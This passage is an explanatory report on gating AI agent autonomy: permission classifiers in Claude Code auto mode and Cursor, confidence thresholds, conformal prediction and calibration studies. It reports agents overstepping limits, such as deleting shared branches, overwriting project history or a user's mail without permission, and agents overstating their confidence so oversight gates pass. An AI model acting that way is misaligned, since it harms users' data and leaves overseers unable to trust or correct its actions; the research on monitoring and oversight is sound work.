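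In these figures, the user's confidence grows, not the agent's, and it grows because the user sees the agent's work. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

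### Letting another model approve

Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands the testers had reviewed to the classifier that checks permissions in Claude Code's auto mode. It blocked 89% of them, including 800 that the testers had approved, and let through only six that the testers had caught.

The classifier doesn't use the agent's confidence. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it never sees the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In an example from the article that closely resembles the mailbox case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent prepared to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matched a pattern. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have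 meant only the branches on their own computer.

The classifier has two stages, and their results show the effect of moving a threshold. The first quickly blocks anything doubtful. Alone, it would stop 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of overeager ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged. Together, they stop only 0.4% of ordinary actions but miss 17% of overeager ones.

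The better setting depends on how often agents overreach. If a missed overeager action is 20 times as bad as a needless block, the lenient setting is better as long as fewer than about 4% of actions are overeager. If it is 1,000 times as bad, that limit drops to about 0.08%. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic tested on only 52 real overeager actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The outside study of permission checkers used requests that left important limits unstated, and it found far more errors of this kind.

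Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It also lists some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

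Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses a similar reviewer. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say they mainly told it to be more cautious the more is at stake, much as the formula recommends. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and usually sends the agent an explanation instead of prompting the user, so only about 7% of chats involve an interruption. They also ran the same cases repeatedly, and when the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually traced the problem to an unclear policy. Interrupting users less often spares their attention, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many risky actions the reviewer lets through.

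### When the confidence is wrong

In the formula, p is the true probability that the user wants the action. Suppose the mailbox agent is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence or more. Each deletion above the threshold then has an expected loss of 4 from errors, compared with 1 for asking. If a mistake carries a loss of 1,000 and the agent is also right only 80% of the time when it reports confidence above the 99.9% threshold, the expected loss is 200 per action.

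A confidence threshold can also give more freedom to the worse-calibrated of two agents. Suppose both are right 80% of the time, but one reports 80% confidence and the other reports 97%. If the threshold is between those figures, the first has to ask and the second can delete without asking, even though it understands the user no better. Raising the threshold helps only if the agent is right more often when it reports higher confidence. Otherwise, the agent takes fewer actions without asking, but those actions are no safer.

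The obvious remedy is to test the gate, but this takes far more work at 99.9% than at 95%. Suppose the true error rate among actions that pass is 0.1%. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. A designer who wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one. For a 95% gate, 59 error-free trials are enough to be equally sure that the error rate is below 5%. The trials must be actions that pass the gate and resemble the agent's future work, and a household mailbox may never supply 3,000 of those.

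Good average calibration isn't enough either, because the agent acts alone on its highest estimates, and many of those are too high. Suppose users want the deletion in exactly 90% of cases of a certain kind. The agent estimates 84% in half of these cases and 96% in the other half, so its estimates are right on average. It should ask in every case, since 90% is below the threshold, but it asks only in the half it underestimated and deletes without asking in the rest. Each of those deletions has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for asking and the 0.8 implied by the agent's estimate.

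The user catches mistakes when the agent asks, but above the threshold the agent acts without asking, so mistakes go unnoticed unless someone complains. To measure how well the threshold works, the designer has to keep asking the user about a random sample of the actions the agent would otherwise take on its own.

### Predicting what the user would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built something close to a confidence gate for personal data. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which information it could share with which tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. For each item, participants could choose to always share, share once and ask again, refuse once and ask again, or never share. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and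 from suggestions based on people who had answered similarly.

The model was right 85.1% of the time when it had to decide every case. When it decided only cases where its confidence was at least 0.91, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left 74.1% of cases to the user. Its confidence was therefore informative, though even the most confident quarter of its predictions fell slightly short of the 95% accuracy that the mailbox formula requires.

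When the model hadn't seen a person's earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, which is worse than always predicting "share", since 69% of the decisions in the test were approvals. Seeing answers from between one and four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The model predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of participants, but it did no better than chance for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. It was right only 59% of the time about payment details, where a mistake could be expensive.

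These figures come from an easier problem than the one a real assistant faces. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, and dropped every answer that included "ask me next time". On average, participants chose those dropped answers more than half the time when the data was needed. The study shows that a model can often predict a settled preference, but it doesn't test whether the model can recognise when someone wants to decide each time.

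The predictions also reproduce the participants' errors. When people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that learns from such approvals can score well by sharing too much.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

If the agent's reported confidence can't be trusted, a designer can set the threshold from its record instead. Conformal prediction, a statistical method much older than language models, does this with a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In their main example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The method works as follows:

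1. A language model lists up to four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then gives each option a probability.
2. Before deployment, the designers do the same for a few hundred past situations in which they know the right option, and record the probability that the model gave it.
3. They choose a target, such as 85%, and find the cutoff that the right option met in about that share of the past situations. With 400 situations, it has to meet the cutoff in at least 341.
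4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that meets the cutoff. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

Suppose the cutoff comes out at 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks. If it gives them 85% and 10%, the robot heats the plastic bowl without asking.

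The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the past cases show how far to trust them. Less reliable probabilities lead to more questions instead of more errors. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, Ren and colleagues' robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. When they switched to GPT-3.5, whose answers were biased towards certain option letters, the robot still chose correctly in 87% of trials but needed help in 86%. Without help, the original model chose correctly only 62% of the time.

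However, the 85% is an average over all situations, including those in which a person chose the answer, so the robot could be right less often when it acts alone. In the kitchen, it acted alone in 33% of trials, and the plan was wrong in 13% of all trials. If all the wrong plans came from trials in which it acted alone, it would have been wrong in 39% of those. Ren and colleagues don't report that this happened, but the guarantee would allow it. A designer who cares about unsupervised mistakes has to measure them separately.

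High targets are also limited by the same shortage of evidence. For a 99.9% target, the method can't rule out any option without at least 999 past cases, so with fewer it would always ask. The designer needs about 3,000 cases to be 95% sure that the cutoff meets that target.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, each of which could fail for an agent working in a mailbox. New cases must come from the same distribution as the past ones. The person must answer faithfully, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do. The robot must also be able to carry out the plan, and in the kitchen it completed 76% of the tasks although it had the right plan for 87%.

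A cutoff set on one kind of case can produce too many or too few errors on another. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when questions came from different subjects than the past cases, the standard method often ruled out the right answer at a higher rate than intended. They corrected for this by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for limiting what agents spend on computing, reports the opposite error. A cutoff set on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases when used on long ones, instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. Adjusting the cutoff after each result brought coverage back to 90.0%.

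That adjustment requires knowing how each case turned out. A mailbox agent learns this when it asks the user, but if it deletes a receipt without asking, the user may not notice until their tax return is due. Neither remedy deals with an attacker, who can deliberately choose messages unlike any of the past cases.

### Learning when to ask and when to check

So far we have assumed that the person answers every question with the same care. *The Oversight Game* lets that care vary too. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone ("play") or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct or stop an action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, its action goes ahead even if the human chose to oversee, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

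The paper proves that, under two conditions, the human is no worse off when the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, meaning that each player's expected payoff is the sum of a shared part, Φ, and a private part that the player's own choices can't affect. Second, the human's private part, which the agent's choices can affect, must not fall when the agent asks less. The paper calls this the ask-burden assumption. Since the agent can't change its own private part, any gain it makes by acting instead of asking must come from a rise in Φ. The human's payoff also includes Φ, and their private part doesn't fall, so they can't be worse off.

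The assumption fails in Emily's case if she values being asked for its own sake. The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem then becomes almost trivial, because anything that helps one helps the other. The hard part is then writing a reward that captures what the human cares about. If nobody lists deleting a receipt as unsafe, the agent and the human will both learn to let it happen.

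Small differences between the two rewards can also add up. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human's loss from the agent's extra autonomy is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, which is close to the penalty of 50 for a serious violation in the paper's first experiment.

In that experiment, an agent trained to cross a grid meets lava that wasn't there during training and that lies on its usual route in three places. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1. Under the threshold formula, the agent should therefore take a step without asking only if it is more than 99.6% sure that the step is safe. The human doesn't know the way and can only substitute a random step that avoids the lava. As the two players learned by trial and error, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and asking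 and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28%.

A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email, payments and smart locks. Two language models with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. This is close to ideal behaviour. The agent learned when to ask from penalties, without ever having to report a confidence.

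The simulated human, though, had been trained on the same reward as the agent and didn't get tired. Real users approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and an agent that learned alongside them might find that asking was rarely worth the penalty. It could also make thousands of mistakes during training, which are harmless with simulated lava and smart locks but would do real damage in a user's mailbox.

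## Testing whether stated confidence predicts success

A confidence gate relies on a score, such as the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed, whereas some agents learn from penalties when to ask. Designers can check whether the score is good enough by comparing it with the outcomes of past cases.

### What a gate needs

Suppose a mailbox agent proposes 1,000 deletions, the user wants 900 of them, and the gate lets a deletion through at 95% confidence or above. One agent reports 90% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has to ask about all 1,000 messages. Lowering the threshold to 90% would let everything through, including the 100 deletions the user doesn't want. Another agent reports 97% for 700 messages and about 74% for the other 300, and is right that often in each group, so it is equally well calibrated. But it can delete 700 messages without asking, 21 of them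 by mistake. If each question adds 1 penalty point and each mistake adds 20, the first agent gets 1,000 points and the second gets 720.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. The agent that always reports 90% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other has 0.77. Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. Both agents have an ECE of zero, so ECE can't show which would make the better gate.

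A gate also needs enough different scores near its threshold. Suppose an agent only reports 80%, 90% or 100%, and the user wants 93% of the 600 deletions it rates at 100%. The gate has to accept all 600 or none, so it can't reach 95% accuracy, even if half of those deletions are much more likely to be wanted than the rest.

### Where the scores come from

A designer can get a confidence score in several ways:

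- Ask the model how likely it is to succeed. This works with any model and adds little expense.
- Use token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If "delete" had a probability of 55% and "archive" 40%, the choice was close. Many commercial models don't reveal these figures.
- Run the task several times and measure how far the runs agree.
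- Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is right. This requires access to the model's internals and many answers that someone has already marked.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared all of these except probes, using five models on four sets of tasks that involve tools and several turns of conversation. Using the best-performing version of each method for each model and set of tasks, the average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement about which tools to use. These averages somewhat overstate the performance a designer could expect, because the designer wouldn't know in advance which version would do best.

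No method was reliable everywhere. In one case, a token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone, so higher first-turn scores usually went with failure. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of these scores as a safety gate without testing it on the specific model and kind of work.

Measuring agreement also took three extra runs per task. A mailbox agent can't delete the same message four times, so it would have to compare plans instead. If it misreads "old" the same way every time, agreement will be perfect even though the reading is wrong.

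### Coding agents that expect to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. These copies could read the code but not run it.

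| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after review | AUROC before starting | AUROC after ordinary review | AUROC after bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models' estimates of success were far higher than their actual success rates, and they barely separated successes from failures. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success. The AUROC figures are rough because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. For GPT after ordinary review, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70.

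Seeing the finished code didn't make the models' estimates of success more accurate, and may have made them less so. On one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, citing uncertainty about the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing plausible-looking code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the task failed. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before starting than after an ordinary review, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

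Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%. It fell in both successful and failed runs, so asking for help whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both. Claude's average rose back to 61% when it was shown the finished code. Only Gemini's estimates became more informative during the run, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

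Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the overconfidence. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one example, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line fix was right, but the fix failed. The bug-finding reviewer had noticed that another part of the program would discard the new information, and estimated 25%. Bug-finding reviews more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52.

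Lowering an overconfident model's average estimate improves its calibration, even if the model has learned nothing about which tasks will fail. This seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures. Claude's fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Claude and Gemini may have found real faults, but the differences could still be due to chance.

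Simple arithmetic can lower the average just as well. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates, and it cut GPT's ECE after ordinary review to 0.01. But the curve always rises, so it never changes the order of the estimates. If GPT gave a broken fix 90% and a working one 70%, the curve might lower these to 37% and 33%, still ranking the broken fix higher. A gate with a 95% threshold would hardly ever open. That is safer than trusting the original estimates, but the user would have to check almost everything.

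### Results on newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since that test. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) covers several of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, but it measures how often they succeed rather than how well they predict their own success. The evidence on prediction comes from slightly older models.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of these, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because problems with high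 estimates are more likely to be ones it overestimated.

The model's ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. With so few successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. A mathematician could use such a ranking to decide what to try first, but it wouldn't work for a permission gate, because the model solved only three of the nine problems it rated at 80% or higher.

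Some models have become better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.07, half that of Opus 4.5, though a human tester did better than any model. Improvements don't always carry over to new tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports better calibration for GPT-5.5 on one group of command-line tasks, but the gains on an independent group were small enough to be due to chance.

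Models may do better with a record of how their earlier work turned out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, describe a system called XConf that works as follows:

1. After each task, it stores the task, the model's stated confidence, the result and a short lesson.
2. When the model finishes a new task, XConf finds 50 similar ones on which it stated similar confidence and calculates how many succeeded.
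3. It shows the model these cases and asks for a new estimate.
4. It averages the new estimate with the success rate from the past cases.

In one illustrative record, an agent ordered groceries and was 90% sure it had succeeded because every command returned a success code. But it had left out the delivery date, so the order defaulted to same-day delivery. This record should lower the agent's confidence the next time it relies on success codes alone.

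Zhang and colleagues tested XConf on four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 23 of 24 comparisons, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well as generating ten answers and measuring their agreement, while requiring a tenth as much generation. Setting aside the 10% of agent tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. But the method depends on someone marking the earlier results, and a record from another model fails when the two models make different mistakes.

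### Training an agent to predict its own failures

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. In the main experiment, the agent carried out household chores in ALFWorld, a simulation it controls through text. It made six attempts at each task. Every step then earned a reward for accurate confidence, based on

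1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of success is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, and stating 80% earns only 0.48.

Hathidara tried four versions of this training. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still succeeded on about 20% of its attempts. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than 20% because failed attempts tend to run longer. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had a calibration error of zero.

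Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

A high score can mean either that the task is easy or that this attempt is going well, so Hathidara measured the two separately. The agent's ability to rank tasks by difficulty rose from an AUROC of 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Its ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task started at 0.61 and did not reliably change. Training did improve this ability in TextWorld, a set of text-based games, but only in the first few steps.

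A mailbox agent's stated confidence might show that clearing out newsletters is riskier than filing receipts, but not whether today's list contains the wrong messages. A designer might not need the agent's opinion to learn which task is riskier. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), for example, predicts coding agents' success on new tasks from task difficulty and agent ability.

Judging each attempt separately matters because agents are inconsistent. In *Multi-step SWE*, Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.5% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts, but only 10.1% of its attempts succeeded. On the tasks it completed at least once, about 63% of its attempts failed.

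Hathidara's main results come from a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A test with a 14-billion-parameter version gave a small improvement in the same direction. Both models are far smaller than those that run most commercial agents, so larger models might learn more from the same training.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

Probes may detect errors that a model doesn't report. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared a probe with other confidence scores on 10,705 questions, nearly all of which required the model to find an answer in a short passage. The model answered 81% correctly. For each score, they looked for a threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers would be right and measured how many answers that threshold accepted. They repeated this on six sets of questions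 that the probe hadn't seen in training.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy | Answers accepted, new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Separate request to judge the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe had the worst calibration of these four scores but was by far the best gate. It usually understated the chance that an answer was right, and Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. The model's stated confidence was well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the overall success rate. Stated confidence also took only 8 values across all 10,705 answers, and the separate judgment took only 13, so both allowed few possible thresholds.

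On the new question sets, the probe still ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but the gate became much less useful, partly because the model answered only 65% of these questions correctly. At the probe's original threshold of 0.5, errors among the accepted answers would have risen from 5% to 12%. The 20.7% figure is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch used the correct answers to the new questions to choose the threshold.

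The study used only gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters. A larger model might judge its own answers much better, so the probe's lead could shrink. Outside developers also can't use probes on models whose internals are kept private. Alves and Vermeersch tried classifiers that read only the passage, question and answer. These matched the AUROC of token probabilities, but could accept at most 22.7% of answers while maintaining 95% accuracy.

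### Confidence rises when it should fall

An agent may take dozens of steps before it does anything irreversible, whereas a question has only one answer to score. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions that required several searches, and two smaller models worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The researchers compared the stated confidence with a predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

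In ALFWorld, the step counter predicted success much better than the agents' stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail. On the search questions, Gemini's runs were so short that the step counter was little help, and Gemini's stated confidence predicted success better.

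All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on. On average, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chances of success by 12 percentage points in its first ten steps and overestimated them by 42 in its last ten. Averaging over a whole run can hide this change because the early and late errors partly cancel. Recalibrating all the steps together hides it too. On the search questions, this cut Qwen2.5-32B's calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged.

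A mailbox agent searches and sorts before it deletes, so the step that most needs a reliable score usually comes late. Designers should test the score separately at the point where the gate will use it. This requires past runs with known outcomes, though perhaps not many. On the search questions, 25 runs were usually enough to improve average calibration, but even 200 did little to improve the ranking.

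### How doubt gets lost between steps

Confidence can also rise because an agent doesn't pass its uncertainty from one step to the next. Suppose a mailbox agent is only 60% sure that school bulletins count as newsletters, but includes them in a list of 400 message numbers for the deletion step. At that step, the agent is 99% sure it can delete the messages on the list. A gate that checks only confidence at the deletion step will let the agent proceed, because the list contains the message numbers but not how confident the agent was in choosing them.

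Software needs a definite command, search query or file name, so a near-tie and an easy choice can produce exactly the same output. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this loss of information "confidence laundering" in their paper *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. A later step may detect that something is wrong, but only from the output, without access to the alternatives the earlier step considered. In their experiments, passing on a signal of the earlier uncertainty made every model they tested less overconfident.

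A single score keeps only part of this information, because it doesn't show whether the agent should ask the user or check a fact. Shi and colleagues propose passing along some of the model's internal state, which may record the reason for the doubt. But a user can't read that state, and another company's model may not be able to use it. For the mailbox, it would be simpler to put the school bulletins on a separate list with a note explaining the doubt.

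Even if every step's score were passed on, the scores would still have to be combined. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the whole job has only an 82% chance. Each step would therefore clear a 95% threshold even though the whole job falls below it.

Steps are rarely independent, however. Lin and colleagues give an example in which each of two steps has a 50% chance of success and one coin toss decides both. If both succeed on heads, the job succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the job never succeeds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases even though each step's score is perfectly calibrated. A gate for a whole job therefore needs scores tested against the outcomes of whole jobs.

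### Success at a task and knowledge of intent

All these studies measure success against something the researchers could check, such as a software test, a proof or a reference answer. They don't directly test confidence about the user's intent, which the threshold formula needs.

The customer-service tasks that Bouchard and Chauhan used come closer, because a simulated customer has a goal that the agent must discover through conversation. But each run gets only a pass or a fail, so an agent that misunderstood the customer gets the same mark as one that understood and then used the wrong tool. An agent can also pass after doing something it had no permission to do. A test that checked only for a list of suggested deletions would have passed Emily's agent, even though it went on to delete some of her mail.

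## Testing whether a model knows what the user wants and allowed

An agent can misread what the user wants, or understand it well and still do something the user never allowed. Research on misreading is mostly about ambiguous requests, such as "clear out the old newsletters", where a good assistant would often ask what the user meant.

### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognise ambiguity with how often they do anything about it. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with labels for ambiguity, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is an ambiguous question, for example, because the versions of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different actresses. Ten models answered the questions, and in a separate test judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model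 checked the answers for clarifying questions. The results for six of the ten were as follows:

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
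| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them when its task was to answer. None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 5%.

However, the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were not good at telling the two kinds apart. With accuracy on each kind weighted equally, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude Haiku asked for clarification more than the others, but did so slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Making these models ask more would therefore have produced many needless questions.

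Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Claude Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o also recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, 62% instead of 80%. A passage can show that a question has an answer without showing which answer the person wanted. Similarly, a mailbox agent that has read all 400 newsletters may become confident enough to act, although none of them explains what the user meant by "old".

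Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answering directly more than asking questions, but they didn't test this. Their models were told to answer, and a wrong guess about an actress does little harm, so answering may often have been the sensible choice.

Those models are now old, but *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A simulated user had a fixed list of preferences for each request and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. If the request mentioned senior employees, for instance, the list might specify whether seniority meant age, rank or joining date. When given no advice about ambiguity, the models usually answered straight away. On AmbigQA, only 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

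Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But its repetitions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, conversations became more than twice as long, and the share without any of these faults fell to 25%. The same instruction worked better for requests to draw charts, where that share rose from 20% to 30%. Dutta and colleagues then reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and refined the instructions, which raised the share to 39% for the first set of requests and 32% for charts. Those conversations came from the same benchmarks, so the refined instructions might help less elsewhere.

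A question can also sound sensible but be of little use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the model's probability for the user's true goal. The agent's average success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. When they instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, it fell to 13.2%. These differences are small for a test of 165 tasks, but they suggest that designers should judge a question by how much the answer reveals about the user's goal.

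### Rating the request separately

An agent that rarely asks for clarification unprompted might do better if it had to rate the request's ambiguity before acting. In Matsnev's method, the agent does this at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent explains its rating, then chooses an action and reports its confidence in that action. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, it must ask for clarification.

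Matsnev tried this with five models in a simulated shop and household, removing details from about half the requests. A shopping request might lose the words "black" and "leather", and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about a shortened request received the full one.

The measure of success was F1, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the vague requests and most of its questions are about vague requests. Compared with agents that reported a single confidence, the separate rating raised average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 in the shop and from 0.39 to 0.68 in the household. An agent that asked about every request would score about 0.67, which is higher than the separate rating's score in the shop and about equal to its score in the household.

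Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked questions about 48% of the vague requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked questions about only 11% of the vague requests, and 27% of its questions were justified. A designer couldn't assume that a rating that worked for chores would work for shopping, let alone email.

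Average task success across all Matsnev's tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes this to agents reasoning about whether the request was complete instead of about the task. The rating also measures only whether the request leaves something out. An agent can misread a complete request, or correctly guess a missing detail from what it knows about the user.

### Knowing when to stop

Sometimes an agent discovers a reason to stop only after it has started work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. Each pair has a task the agent should complete and a version with a single change that means it should refuse or ask. The change might remove a detail, make two instructions conflict, break a tool or add contradictory records. In one task, the user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document, but the official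 register lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

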